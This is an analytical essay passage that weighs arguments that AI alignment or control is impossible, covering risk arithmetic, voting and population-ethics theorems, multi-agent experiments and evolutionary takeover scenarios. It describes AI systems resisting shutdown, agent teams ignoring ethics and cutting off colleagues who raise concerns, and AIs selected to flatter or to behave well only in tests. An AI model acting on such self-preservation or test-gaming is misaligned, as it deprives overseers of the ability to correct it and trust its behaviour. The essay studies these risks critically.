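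Shareholders know less about a company than its managers do, and managers sometimes use this advantage to enrich themselves. Shareholders can still fire them, and the police can remove a manager who refuses to leave. So shareholders' control depends partly on allies who are stronger than the manager. It isn't clear who could provide that help against a superintelligence, except perhaps other AIs, which people would also have to control.

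AI should be easier to manage than employees in one respect. Yampolskiy quotes the researcher Baumann, who points out that a company has to hire managers with the motives they already have, whereas engineers can design an AI's goals and internal structure. This advantage is limited today because developers train AI systems without fully understanding the result.

Yampolskiy himself raises the case of babies, who get much more capable adults to look after them and are far better off for it. But he is right that babies aren't in control, since a father can decide that his crying baby needs to sleep anyway. Parents' concern for their babies comes from evolution, and the babies had no part in designing it. So the example shows that the weaker party can do well under a benevolent guardian, but not that it can correct or stop one.

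Voters and owners keep some control because they can judge results, withdraw what the other side needs, or call on stronger allies, none of which requires being smarter than the other side. Whether people could still do any of these things with a superintelligence would depend on how it was built and how much they had already handed over to it.

### The perpetual safety machine

Yampolskiy has another argument, which applies even if people can control a superintelligence very well for a time. On Lex Fridman's podcast, he compared permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) reconstructs his reasoning. Permanent safety would require the most complex software ever written to stay free of bugs for a hundred years or more, while the system learned, modified itself and dealt with malicious people. No complex software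 has ever stayed free of bugs for that long. Formal verification can't reach complete certainty, and a self-modifying system could store parts of its code outside itself. A failure that caused extinction would leave no chance to try again.

These premises are too weak to support the analogy with perpetual motion. The laws of thermodynamics rule out every perpetual motion machine, including designs nobody has thought of, and Yampolskiy has no comparable law about safety. Ashby's law may be the nearest candidate. Ashby himself compared it to the conservation of energy, but it doesn't rule out permanent control. Without such a law, Yampolskiy is left with an argument about accumulating risk.

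If the chance of disaster in year t, given survival until then, is r_t, then the chance of surviving n years is

(1 − r_1)(1 − r_2) … (1 − r_n)

With a constant yearly risk of 0.1%, the chance of surviving 1,000 years is 0.999^1000, or about 37%, and it approaches zero over time. But if the risk starts at 0.1% and falls steadily, halving every ten years, the yearly risks add up to only about 1.5% over all future time, so the chance of surviving forever is about 98.5%.

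In general, the chance of surviving forever is above zero if the yearly risks have a finite total and no single year is certain to bring disaster. If the total grows without limit, disaster is certain eventually. "Eventually" can be a very long time, though, as these examples show:

| Yearly risk | Chance of surviving 1,000 years | Chance of surviving a million years |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at 0.1% | 37% | Practically zero |
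| Starts at 0.1% and halves every ten years | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| The same, but never falls below one in a million | 98.4% | 36% |
| 0.1% in year 1, half that in year 2, a third in year 3, and so on | 99.3% | 98.6% |

Under the last pattern, disaster is eventually certain, but its probability would take more than 10^300 years to reach 50%, so that certainty is no reason to worry. The argument works only if the risk stays high enough for long enough to matter.

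### Would the risk keep falling?

Yampolskiy's "Fundamental Thesis of Security" is that every security system eventually fails, and that if yours hasn't failed yet, you should "just wait longer". No observation could refute this, because a system that hasn't failed yet could still fail later. The thesis also leaves open how often systems fail and whether later ones fail less often.

Self-modification is a better reason to expect a lasting risk. If an AI changes itself every year, a good safety record is partly the record of earlier versions. In a passage that Yampolskiy quotes, Yudkowsky says an impossibility proof could show that an AI can't keep its goals knowably stable through many rounds of self-modification with a "bounded low cumulative failure probability". This phrase means that the total risk stays small, and Yampolskiy doesn't prove that it can't.

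The risk of one kind of failure, random errors in copying an AI's goals, can fall fast enough that the total stays small even over endless time. Suppose an AI copies its goals to new hardware once a year and checks each copy for random errors. With a suitable check of k bits, the chance that a random corruption goes unnoticed is about 1 in 2^k, so each extra bit halves the risk. If the AI added one bit each year, the total risk over all future time would be at most twice the first year's. The check wouldn't help if the original goals were bad, or if the AI changed them deliberately.

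Malicious people are harder to deal with. Yampolskiy quotes an argument that anyone who gets hold of a safe AI could remove its safeguards and distribute the altered version. Risk also depends on how many systems there are, so if each becomes half as dangerous every ten years while their number doubles, the total risk stays roughly the same.

On the other side, people learn from accidents and near misses. The AI researcher Yann LeCun, a prominent optimist, compares AI to turbojets, which engineers made safer by refining the design over decades. They could do that because a crash didn't wipe out humanity, so the comparison works best for AI failures that humanity would survive.

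A yearly risk can also fall simply because people were unsure at the start how safe the system was. Suppose there is a 90% chance that a design is permanently safe, and a 10% chance that it carries a 1% risk of disaster every year. The risk in the first year is 0.1%, the same as in the first example. But the chance of surviving 1,000 years is about 90%, compared with 37% in that example, because most of the doubt was about which kind of design people had built. Each safe year makes it more likely that the design is permanently safe. This would be much less reassuring if a dangerous AI might behave well for decades while it waited for an opportunity.

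So we can't safely assume that the risk would stay constant or that it would steadily fall. Yampolskiy gives good reasons to think safety would need continual work, but not to think that work must fail.

### Where he and the optimists disagree

Koçak and colleagues compared Yampolskiy's reasoning with LeCun's, also from the Fridman podcast. They used two language models to extract each speaker's premises and a third to combine the results. According to their analysis, both men regard extinction as unacceptable, and their dispute comes down to three disagreements:

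- whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up
- whether good AIs could stop rogue ones and so make catastrophic failures recoverable
- whether the history of people finding countermeasures to new technologies tells us anything about risks that allow no second chance

Koçak and colleagues found a similar pattern across the podcast. They compared optimistic and pessimistic arguments about existential risk and found 7,526 pairs with conflicting conclusions. On average, about 40% of the root disagreements in a pair were about what causes what, 26% were about what will happen, 19% were about present or past facts, and only 11% were about values. Two human reviewers accepted 196 of 200 extracted arguments without reservation. This is good evidence that the models can summarise an argument, but not that they can find the root of a disagreement. The researchers didn't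 judge whether any of the arguments are sound.

They classify the dispute over bug-free software as a consequence of the one over gradual progress, which looks doubtful. If they were right, the software dispute would disappear once the two men agreed about how fast AI will improve. But Yampolskiy could accept that progress will be slow and still think that no software stays free of bugs for a century.

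Yampolskiy and LeCun also seem to mean different things by success. In the reconstruction, Yampolskiy concludes that nobody can guarantee permanent safety, and LeCun concludes that people can manage the risks as they arise. Someone could consistently believe both, as most people do about air travel. For the lack of a guarantee to be a reason for alarm, Yampolskiy has to show that the remaining risk is large, and that depends on the forecasts he and LeCun disagree about.

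## The argument that human values give no single target

Another argument for impossibility would apply even if engineers could verify any system and give it any goal they chose. It holds that nothing definite exists to align an AI to. The forum post *Why solving alignment is likely a category mistake* considers several possible targets, including the values of one particular group, an objective morality, and what humanity would want if it were wiser. It concludes that these options conflict, and that a "stable, universally agreed-upon target" is implausible from the outset. The argument runs:

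1. An AI is aligned only if it matches human values.
2. People's values conflict, and they change over time.
3. No way of combining conflicting values is the correct one.
4. So an AI has nothing to match, and no AI can be aligned.

Hardly anyone disputes the second premise. Economists and philosophers have proved theorems that seem to support the third, and Yampolskiy cites several of them as evidence that AI is uncontrollable. The first premise gets less attention, but it is the weakest of the three.

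### Three people and three options

Suppose Ann, Ben and Cara have an AI that will spend their town's spare money on a park, a library or a clinic. They rank the options like this:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Park | Library | Clinic |
| Ben | Library | Clinic | Park |
| Cara | Clinic | Park | Library |

The park beats the library 2–1, with votes from Ann and Cara. The library beats the clinic 2–1, with votes from Ann and Ben. But the clinic beats the park 2–1, with votes from Ben and Cara. Each person's ranking is consistent, but the majority's preferences go in a circle.

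The formal definition of alignment gave humanity a score, U_H, for every option. No set of scores can match the majority's preferences here, because the park would need a higher score than the library, the library a higher score than the clinic, and the clinic a higher score than the park.

If the town holds two votes, with the winner of the first facing the remaining option, the option that comes last always wins. Whoever sets the order therefore decides the result, and that might be the AI's developer or the AI itself.

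The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in the early 1950s that the problem goes well beyond majority voting. *Representative Social Choice* (2024) lists his four conditions for a method of combining people's rankings:

- Unrestricted domain: the method works whatever rankings people have.
- Pareto efficiency: if everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the group's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two.
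- Non-dictatorship: no one person's ranking always decides the group's.

With three or more options, no method can meet all four conditions and always produce a consistent ranking. Majority voting meets the conditions, but it can rank A above B, B above C, and C above A.

Developers often train AI on people's judgments of which answers are better, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. *AI Alignment and Social Choice* (2023) applies Arrow's theorem to this method and concludes that no unique voting rule lets developers treat everyone who gives feedback equally. This result is weaker than it may sound, because the theorem still allows many rules that each give up something. For instance, the town could roll a die, and Ann, Ben and Cara would have little to complain about, since the three options have equal support.

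The same paper also uses a theorem by the economist Amartya Sen. In Sen's example, there is a single copy of a racy novel. A prude wants nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let his neighbour enjoy it. The neighbour would most like the prude to read it, but would rather read it himself than have nobody read it. If each man decides what he reads, "nobody" beats "the prude", and "the neighbour" beats "nobody". But both men prefer "the prude" to "the neighbour", which completes another circle. Most societies avoid the problem by letting people choose their own books, whatever others would prefer them to read.

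*Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (Eckersley, 2019) suggests that Arrow's theorem may not apply to AI, because the theorem assumes that nobody can compare the strength of different people's preferences. Suppose an AI could, and found that Ben strongly prefers the library while Ann only slightly prefers the park. It could score each preference by its strength, add up the scores, and choose the library. Scoring different people's preferences on the same scale is hard, but Arrow's theorem doesn't show that it's impossible.

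### When one person's values go round in a circle

Eckersley, who worked at the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit, is more worried about population ethics. This branch of philosophy compares outcomes in which different numbers of people exist, with different levels of welfare. Here the difficulty doesn't come from disagreement, because one person's own convictions can conflict. The simplest theorem he describes, by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius, has four conditions:

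- Quality: some population of equally and very happy people is at least as good as any population, however large, whose lives are barely worth living.
- Dominance addition: making everyone better off and adding more people with lives worth living doesn't make things worse.
- Inequality aversion: if a very happy group lives alongside a large enough group of much worse-off people, it would be at least as good for everyone to have an equal level of welfare somewhere between the two, even if that level is low.
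- Egalitarian dominance: if two populations are the same size and the first is perfectly equal, the first is better if everyone in it is better off than everyone in the second.

Each condition sounds reasonable, but no consistent ranking can satisfy them all. Suppose a welfare of 100 is a wonderful life and anything from 1 to 3 is a life barely worth living:

1. In World A, 1,000 people each have a welfare of 100. Assume this is the population that the quality condition says exists.
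2. World B raises those people to 101 and adds a huge number of people at 1. By dominance addition, B is at least as good as A.
3. World C has as many people as B, all at 2. If B added enough people, C is at least as good as B by inequality aversion.
4. World D has the same number of people, all at 3. By egalitarian dominance, D is better than C.
5. So D is better than A. But everyone in D has a life barely worth living, so by the quality condition A is at least as good as D.

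Eckersley also reports Arrhenius's theorem that any complete ranking of populations implies at least one of six unpleasant conclusions. The most famous is the Repugnant Conclusion, that for any population of very happy people, a large enough population with lives barely worth living would be better. Another is the Sadistic Conclusion, that adding a few horribly tortured people can be better than adding many people whose lives are good.

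These theorems still apply when an AI learns its values from people. If it learns a complete ranking, that ranking must violate one of the conditions.

Eckersley's answer is to give AI uncertain objectives. In one version, the AI can treat some pairs of outcomes as impossible to compare. At least two links in the circle must be uncertain in this way, because if only one were, the other links would together settle that comparison.

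Another version gives each comparison a probability. No ranking can satisfy every link of the circle, so the links' chances of being wrong must add up to at least 100%. In a circle with four links, like the one above, at least one link must have a 25% or greater chance of being wrong. An AI with this kind of uncertainty could act when one option was clearly likely to be best and ask for human supervision when none was.

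Eckersley conjectures that powerful AIs whose goals are open-ended and certain would almost always try to disempower others, while AIs with uncertain goals would leave people alone unless those people threatened a wide range of goals. He doesn't prove either conjecture, and he admits that no way of acting under this uncertainty is ideal. Still, he is offering advice about how to design AI. Yampolskiy makes a much stronger claim, using the same theorems to argue that no design will work.

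### A target that people dispute and AI can move

Großmann raises two further difficulties with choosing a target for an AI. Even after people choose one, someone has to find out what they want, and their behaviour is incomplete evidence of that. Their values also change, and views that were common a few decades ago can be unacceptable today.

He also thinks AI may change the values people use to judge it, which he calls "performative target shift". For example, people who talk to AI systems every day might gradually become more willing to let them act independently. A company that measures alignment by how much users approve of its AI could then raise its score either by making the AI behave better or by changing what users approve of.

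This is a serious problem for any test that relies on approval. But schools, newspapers and parents also shape the values people later judge them by, and we can still tell a good school from a cult. Developers could compare an AI's behaviour with standards fixed in advance, as Großmann recommends for judging misalignment. Fixed standards go out of date, though, so people would have to revise them without letting the AI steer the revision.

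### Aligned individuals and misaligned groups

Großmann's third point is that individually aligned systems can form a harmful group. One experiment he cites is in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (2026), by Shen, Zhu and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic. They gave 12 tasks to a single AI agent and to a team of agents running on the same model.

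In ten of the tasks, the AI played a consultancy writing a proposal for a client. Shen and colleagues based these tasks on conduct that US federal agencies had penalised. One client was a regional bank that wanted higher profits, which the lender Countrywide Financial had pursued through discriminatory lending. In the team version, managers, specialists and interns worked by email. A language model graded each proposal on its business value and on how well it followed the published principles that Anthropic trains its Claude models on.

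The other two tasks were to write software. One program recommended news articles, and false stories attracted more views. The other decided which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, and treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one.

With Claude Opus 4.1, the teams did better than single agents on business goals but worse on ethics. People who rated 74 of the proposals without knowing which came from teams gave the single agents' proposals an average ethics score of 0.72 out of 1, and the teams' proposals 0.38. Single agents refused more tasks, but this explained only about 22% of the difference in the automated ethics scores. In the transcripts, agents with narrow jobs such as financial projections tended to ignore ethics, and some stopped emailing colleagues who raised concerns.

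This is good evidence that testing agents one at a time isn't enough, but it doesn't establish a general rule about groups. With the newer Claude Opus 4.5, the ethics gap shrank from 0.48 to 0.05 in the consultancy tasks and from 0.15 to 0.01 in the sepsis task, though it stayed at about 0.14 in the news task. Shen and colleagues found no consistent gap in the OpenAI models they tried. They could measure misalignment only because they had a written standard to compare behaviour with, so people can set a usable target even if they can't set a perfect one.

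Großmann also cites *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues, 2026). In its experiments, 50 AI agents saw one another's opinions, and each was repeatedly asked which of two positions it supported. On some questions, a group that would reach one answer from an even split settled on the opposite answer if 45 of the 50 agents started with it. But "aligned" here only means following the model's default opinion, and one of the questions was about cats or dogs. The results show that models conform, but they are little evidence of whether models become dangerous.

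### Principles chosen by a fair process

The main philosophical reply accepts that people will go on disagreeing. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) argues that the central task is to find fair principles that people with different moral beliefs could endorse, which doesn't require identifying the true ones. Gabriel and Geoff Keeling develop this in *A Matter of Principle*, which proposes that AI should follow principles produced by a fair process. Its operation would then be justifiable to the people it affects, including those who would have chosen other principles.

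In *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* (2023), Weidinger, McKee and colleagues tested one such process on 2,508 people across five studies. They borrowed the philosopher John Rawls's idea that people choose fairly when they don't know what position they will occupy. Participants who didn't know their position more often chose principles that favoured the worst-off, and more often endorsed them on reflection. So a process can bring people closer to agreement, although it doesn't make them unanimous.

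Großmann finds this more plausible than looking for one correct set of values, but objects that it replaces the problem of finding the right values with the problem of defining a fair process. He is right, and people's disagreements about processes could form a circle too. But people often agree on a process when they can't agree on a result, which is why losing candidates usually accept elections.

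Agreed principles also leave many cases undecided. Razeghi (2026), in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, cites findings that in a substantial share of the comparisons used to train AI, the principles conflict or don't favour either answer. Someone still has to interpret them, as judges interpret laws. Current training methods may not do this legitimately. Nick Schuster and Daniel Kilov argue that none of the three leading methods justifies an AI's answers to morally controversial questions, according to the research group MINT's summary of their work, *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment*.

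### A thinner target

A more direct reply is that avoiding catastrophe doesn't require a complete ranking of outcomes. Suppose the town's AI has a fourth option, which is to kill Ann, Ben and Cara. All three rank it last, so every other option beats it 3–0. The AI can know to avoid it without resolving their disagreement about the park, the library and the clinic. This is consistent with Arrow's theorem, whose Pareto condition requires any method to rank one option above another when everyone does.

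A target like "don't kill people or take away their power to decide" only has to separate acceptable outcomes from unacceptable ones. The essay *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* makes the related point that if an AI pursues its own long-term goals extremely hard, even small flaws in those goals could be disastrous. The essay favors AI that follows instructions safely, which it argues leaves much more room for error.

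A thin target also avoids some problems in population ethics. An AI that maximised total happiness might replace humanity with a larger number of happier beings. A rule against killing existing people would forbid this, regardless of which ranking of populations is best.

The thin target has vague edges. If an AI gives such good advice that people stop thinking for themselves, it isn't clear whether it has disempowered them. But people can disagree about such borderline cases and still agree about clear ones. An AI could also follow moral rules and still be unsafe. *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence* (D'Alessandro, 2024) notes that an ethics of rules and duties looks like an attractive target for AI, partly because it is popular and relatively tractable. But an AI that never broke a promise might refuse to shut down because it had promised someone to finish a job.

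A minimal goal is easier to state than a full set of values, but it may be no easier to give to an AI. MIRI's main worry, that nobody can reliably give an AI any chosen goal, applies to both.

### Institutions that work without a complete ranking

Governments already make life-and-death decisions without a satisfactory ranking of outcomes. Britain's National Health Service, for example, uses a measure that values each year of life according to its quality. Eckersley says the impossibility theorems apply to this measure as they would to an AI that used it. The health service still treats patients, and people can appeal its decisions or vote for a government that will change them.

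These safeguards matter more than the measure's consistency. A superintelligence that pursued the same measure as hard as it could, with nobody able to correct it, might do terrible things that a health service never would. This is a good reason not to give a superintelligence a single fixed objective and unlimited power, but a much weaker reason to think that no superintelligence could avoid catastrophe.

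The argument from values also applies to other systems that make decisions for people who disagree, such as health services. Someone who wanted to ban superintelligence on this ground, but not health services, would need to add that a superintelligence's mistakes would be much larger or harder to reverse.

Großmann wants people to keep monitoring how AI affects society, to reassess which uses need restricting, and to hold those who deploy AI responsible for what it does. He doesn't call for a ban. If AI agents flooded public offices with applications, for example, he would want developers and the offices to work together on a response. He worries that waiting for a solution to alignment, which may never come, will delay measures like these. They suit harms that a society can notice and recover from, but they would be of little use if people made one mistake with a superintelligence and then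 could not stop it.

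## Substrate-needs convergence and other evolutionary arguments

Landry and Ellen think the Earth would become uninhabitable even if people agreed on a target for a superintelligence, gave it that target, and checked that it had adopted it. They think self-sustaining machines would evolve towards making the planet suit them, a process called substrate-needs convergence. A substrate is the material something is made of, mostly silicon and metal for a computer, and mostly water and carbon compounds for a person.

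Most other arguments for impossibility try to show that nobody can guarantee safety, but Landry and Ellen go further and say that disaster is certain if self-sufficient machines last long enough. Will Petillo, who hosts welcome meetings for the campaign group PauseAI, has written a series of posts explaining the idea. In its introduction, *Substrate Needs Convergence*, he presents the theory as a claim about what is possible in principle and concludes that the only way to be safe from AGI is not to build it. The protest group Stop AI relies on the same argument.

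### From a spare part to a dead planet

In *What if Alignment is Not Enough?*, Petillo lays out the argument in nine steps without saying whether he believes it. It starts with machines that no longer need people. Robots mine ore, factories turn it into chips and more robots, and other robots repair the factories. Ellen treats all of this as one AGI with many parts. The argument doesn't cover an AI that depends on people for chips and electricity.

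The parts vary because software learns from its surroundings and no two pieces of hardware are exactly alike. Say one repair robot learns to order spare parts a little earlier than it needs them. It spends less time broken down, and the system copies software from its most reliable robots, so the habit spreads. After a while most robots hoard spares, and the mines and factories expand to supply them, even though no one, including the AI in charge, chose this.

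That AI would try to keep such habits in check, but its sensors and models can't cover everything, so it would miss some effects. Any missed effects that helped parts last or multiply would become more common.

The last part of the argument is that machines need different conditions from people. Making chips involves temperatures and chemicals that would kill a person, and the oxygen and water that people need can corrode metal. As the machines multiplied, the conditions that suited them would spread. Petillo thinks humanity has some hope of not destroying its environment only because people need that environment to survive. Machines wouldn't need it, so they wouldn't have that reason to preserve it.

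Ellen reports Landry's estimate that this would take less than 500 years. He explains that selection could repurpose software that already works, that code copies easily between standard machines, and that factories could produce new hardware in days or months, whereas people take decades to grow up. He adds that conditions on Earth are far from what machines need, so they would change it a lot. These are good reasons to expect machines to evolve faster than animals, but they don't establish the 500-year figure.

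### Evolution without a plan

A better-known argument, instrumental convergence, reaches a similar conclusion from an AI's goals. It holds that very different goals lead to some of the same intermediate ones, such as staying in operation and gathering resources. In Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), the philosopher Maarten Boudry quotes Stuart Russell's summary: "You can't fetch coffee if you're dead." A robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee therefore has a reason to stop people from switching it off.

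*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) applies this to the way developers improve AI. Optimising a system for performance and autonomy favours behaviour that preserves more ways to succeed. Controls remove some of those ways, so the optimisation also favours resisting controls.

The robots in Ellen's example hoard spares, but not as part of a plan to take over the planet. He compares them with small dinosaurs whose hair-like projections later became feathers. The dinosaurs had no incentive to grow feathers, and weren't trying to fly.

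Ellen also uses the example of the parasite toxoplasma, which can make a rat approach the smell of cats instead of running away. The cat eats the rat and becomes the parasite's next host. The rat is far cleverer than the parasite, but this doesn't protect it. Ellen thinks an AI might be even less protected, because a variant that helped the whole system grow wouldn't harm its host, so the host would have no reason to fight it.

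The two arguments call for different remedies. Building an AI that wouldn't resist being switched off would answer the worry about instrumental convergence for that AI, but Landry could reply that selection would still act on its parts.

Boudry finds evolution a more credible danger than instrumental convergence, which he says depends on disputed assumptions about how thinking and motivation fit together. He points out that natural selection has already produced plenty of selfish and aggressive creatures. In his blog post *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, he calls instrumental convergence weak and speculative. That seems too harsh. MIRI is right that being shut down would get in the way of almost any long project, although whether an AI would resist depends on how people built it.

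### Which premises hold up

The premises of substrate-needs convergence vary a lot in strength:

| Premise | Standing |
|---|---|
| Machines could mine, build and repair everything they need without people | Plausible, though nobody has built such an ecosystem |
| No system can foresee every effect of its own parts | Established |
| Some unforeseen changes would help parts to last or multiply | Plausible, and very likely in a large ecosystem that keeps learning |
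| Selection makes those changes more common | Established, if copies inherit them and nothing removes them fast enough |
| Preventing this takes more control than any system can have | Asserted |
| Machines need conditions that would kill people | Established inside some factories, asserted for the whole planet |
| Machines would outcompete living things | Plausible |

The fifth premise makes the conclusion "inevitable" rather than "likely". Without it, the other premises describe a danger that a capable system might or might not manage. Ellen agrees that the fifth premise is the crux, and Petillo says that proving it is beyond the scope of his post.

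Ellen argues that control and evolution both work through feedback, but evolution has far more of it. An AI can correct only the effects it detects and models, whereas selection acts on every physical effect that helps a part persist. A more intelligent AI would have more parts, which could interact in many more ways. He says anyone who disagrees must first show that the AI could model the forces of selection inside its own hardware.

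Petillo, in *All of WillPetillo's Comments + Replies*, compresses the dilemma into a formula:

y = x^a − x^b

Here x is the AI's capability and y is its effect on the world, where positive values are good. The exponent a describes how fast the power to control the system grows with capability, and b describes how fast the amount that needs controlling grows. If x is 10, a is 2 and b is 3, then y is 100 − 1,000, or −900. Swapping the exponents gives +900. So whether the effect is good or bad depends on which exponent is larger, and nobody has measured either.

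### Does control have to be complete?

Ellen's comparison doesn't settle the matter, because a controller can miss some effects as long as it removes harmful variants faster than they multiply.

Suppose one robot in a million hoards spare parts, and the ratio of hoarders to other robots grows by 1% each month. If nothing stops them, hoarders will make up half of all robots after about 116 years. Now suppose the AI inspects its robots and catches and resets only 2% of the hoarders each month. The ratio then shrinks by about 1% a month (1.01 × 0.98 ≈ 0.99). Even if one robot in a million started hoarding every month, hoarders would level off at about one in 10,000.

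The AI doesn't need to model evolution to do this, or to predict which robot will start hoarding next, just as a gardener can pull weeds without knowing in advance where they will come up.

Ellen reasonably replies that inspections select for whatever they miss. Bacteria that survive an antibiotic go on to multiply, and the same could happen with robots that hid their spares or hoarded something nobody was counting. If the AI never catches a variant, that variant's removal rate is zero and the 116 years start again.

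But the variant then has to stay hidden when half of all robots have it. Mines and factories that have doubled in size to supply extra spares are harder to miss than a few extra spares in one warehouse, and an AI could limit their size without knowing why they were growing. The premise requires that every possible system eventually face a change that it fails to notice, or can no longer reverse, before the damage is fatal, and Ellen hasn't shown this.

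Petillo offers a different reason for doubting control. In *The Robot, the Puppet-master, and the Psychohistorian*, he argues that a self-sufficient AGI would have to steer a world that is "always one chaotic interaction away from total unpredictability". He thinks the world is less like a box of gas than like three bodies orbiting one another. In the gas, the movements of individual atoms average out, so we can predict the pressure without tracking each one. With three orbiting bodies, a tiny error in measuring their positions can grow until the prediction is useless.

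The world is probably more like the three bodies in many respects. But we can sometimes control things that we can't predict. The James Webb Space Telescope moves under the pull of the Sun and the Earth in an unstable orbit, where small errors grow. Its operators measure its position and correct its course with a short burn every few weeks. This shows that chaos alone doesn't make control impossible. It doesn't prove that anyone could control a whole planet of machines, since it works only as long as the fuel lasts and someone keeps watching.

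### Would machines need the whole Earth?

Landry argues in a dialogue called *No People as Pets* that carbon-based life and machine life can't share a planet. Roman Yen summarises the dialogue in *On the possibility of impossibility of AGI Long-Term Safety*. According to Yen, reactions between carbon compounds generally happen at −100 to 500 °C, and reactions between silica compounds at 500 to 3,000 °C, so people would need a barrier between themselves and the machines. Only the machines could maintain it, and it would have to be perfect forever, because a single machine that got through a pinhole could replicate until nothing else was left.

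The temperatures are weaker evidence than they seem, because a machine that needs extreme heat in one place doesn't need it everywhere. Chip factories already use furnaces that would kill anyone inside, yet people work safely nearby. The finished chips work well at temperatures people find comfortable.

Growth is a better reason to worry. Humanity uses about 20 terawatts of power, and the Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight. If machines ran on nuclear fusion and doubled their energy use every ten years, starting from today's human total, they would use about 20,000 terawatts after a century. The waste heat alone would warm the planet by roughly 10 °C, even if mild temperatures suited every machine better.

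The requirement for a perfect barrier assumes that nothing behind it could deal with an intruder. Countries have imperfect borders but still remove some invasive species before they spread. If the intruders were intelligent machines and only humans were defending against them, a single gap might well be enough to let them spread, but a friendly AI could also patrol the human side.

Yen argues that no AI would bother, because people would have nothing to offer it. He divides what people can trade into physical labour, intelligence and reproduction, and says machines would want none of these from us. A commenter called Linda objects that this restates the ordinary alignment problem. An AI won't care about people unless they build it to, but Yen hasn't shown that they couldn't.

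Landry replies that alignment depends on metabolism, the way something gets and uses energy. The more metabolism two agents share, the more their interests will converge over time, and he calls this "the general theory of alignment convergence". Lions and gazelles are a problem for the theory, since they have similar metabolisms but conflicting interests. Yen's article contains another counterexample. Asked what would happen if AI ran on carbon-based chips, he says it could still compete with us for resources, as humans did with chimpanzees. Humans did so even though chimpanzees share almost all of our biochemistry.

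### Sacred cows and werewolves

The most persistent critic in the forum discussions thinks that displacement by machines is plausible, and that Ellen weakens a valuable idea by calling displacement inevitable. In this critic's view, Ellen has at best shown that the problem is unsolvable in practice. Ellen answers that this would be enough reason to restrict AI companies. He may be right, but that is a different claim from the one he set out to defend, and defending it requires estimates of how likely the danger is and how soon it could arrive.

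The same critic points out that machines could use the rest of the solar system. Ellen compares this to expecting an invasive species in Australia to agree to move to another island. Some machines might leave, but any that stayed would do better on Earth than those that spent resources on the journey. Petillo similarly imagines an AGI commanding thousands of robots and factories. It could mine Mars and the Earth at the same time, so it would have no reason to choose between them. Both replies give reasons to doubt that machines will leave on their own. They don't rule out machines that people have designed to leave the Earth alone, unless selection always overrides such a design, which is the fifth premise.

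As an example of the restraint machines might show, the critic mentions that most Hindus in India don't eat cows, although they could. Ellen says that Hinduism is only about 4,000 years old, far too young for evolution to have undone it. This is compatible with Ellen's expectation that machines will ruin the Earth in under 500 years, because what matters is the number of generations. There have been about 160 human generations in 4,000 years, and machines that reproduced monthly would get through as many in 13 years. The example is therefore weak evidence, for or against, about whether machines would restrain themselves. Ellen also says that nearly every machine would have to show restraint, but that isn't so if some machines can stop the others, as police do.

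Another critic suggests that an aligned superintelligence would notice the problem and solve it, perhaps by moving its software onto living tissue. Ellen replies that the system would then no longer be artificial, so the argument wouldn't apply. This reply protects the argument by narrowing it. If an AI could avoid the problem by changing what it was made of, people would have a way to build a safe one, whether or not Ellen called it artificial.

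As a last resort, the AI could shut itself down. A commenter on Petillo's post compares it to a villager who learns that a werewolf's bite will make him kill everyone he loves at the next full moon. If he really cares about them, he will kill himself first. Petillo thinks the outcome depends on when the AI discovers the danger it poses. In a laboratory, it may only have to convince its operators that building such machines is a bad idea. If it already runs factories all over the world, the parts that resist being switched off will be the ones that survive the attempt. That danger is a good reason to settle the question before anyone builds such a system.

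People have found all of this hard to check. When one reader asked for a link to the proof of the fifth premise, Ellen didn't give one. He said the proof uses unfamiliar language and people tend to dismiss it after some light reading. In his experience, conversations about it usually fail unless the other person puts in at least a fifth of the time he does. He had found two people who were patient enough, Linda and the researcher Anders Sandberg, and had held three long calls with them.

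New proofs can be hard to follow, and Ellen mentions Gödel's as an example. But Gödel published his in full, and the mathematician John von Neumann worked out one of its main consequences within months of hearing about it. Until experts can do something similar with Landry's proof, the rest of us have little reason to believe the fifth premise has a proof.

### What natural selection needs

In 1970 the biologist Richard Lewontin listed three conditions for natural selection. Individuals must vary, some must survive and reproduce more than others, and offspring must inherit some of the traits responsible. The conditions don't mention genes or living things, so machines could meet them. Copying alone isn't enough, though. Most computer viruses make exact copies of themselves, which leaves no variation for selection to act on.

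Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that AI meets all three of these conditions. There are many AI systems, they differ in how well they do, and developers keep and copy features of the successful ones. He thinks we can predict where this leads without knowing how future AI will work, just as people predicted eclipses before they understood gravity.

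Hendrycks argues that selection tends to produce selfish creatures. Altruism evolves only in special circumstances, such as when animals help their relatives or can expect a favour in return. Advanced AIs wouldn't be our relatives and would gain little from our favours, so he expects those that look after themselves to outcompete the rest.

Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?* (2025), accept that AI may meet Lewontin's conditions but deny that selfishness follows. They use the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's framework, in which evolution can be Darwinian to different degrees. In the most clearly Darwinian cases, offspring inherit from a few parents, and changes are small and unplanned. In AI development, by contrast, companies borrow ideas from each other, so a system can inherit from many others, and engineers sometimes replace a whole design at once. Most importantly, engineers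 have some idea of what a change will do before they make it.

Boudry and Friederich think domestication is a better comparison. In a talk summarised in the Foresight Institute's *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?*, Boudry gives the example of dogs, which people bred to be friendly and obedient. Competition to be chosen by breeders can be fierce, but aggression doesn't win it. Likewise, companies may compete ruthlessly while selecting AIs that are helpful and polite. According to the summary, selfish AIs are unlikely even in a highly competitive race. The paper makes the weaker claim that it isn't clear selection would favour them.

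The cautious version is right. Breeders select for what they can see and want. People who liked flat faces bred bulldogs that struggle to breathe. A company that selects AIs for how much customers like them may get AIs that flatter them, and one that selects for good behaviour in tests may get an AI that behaves well only in tests.

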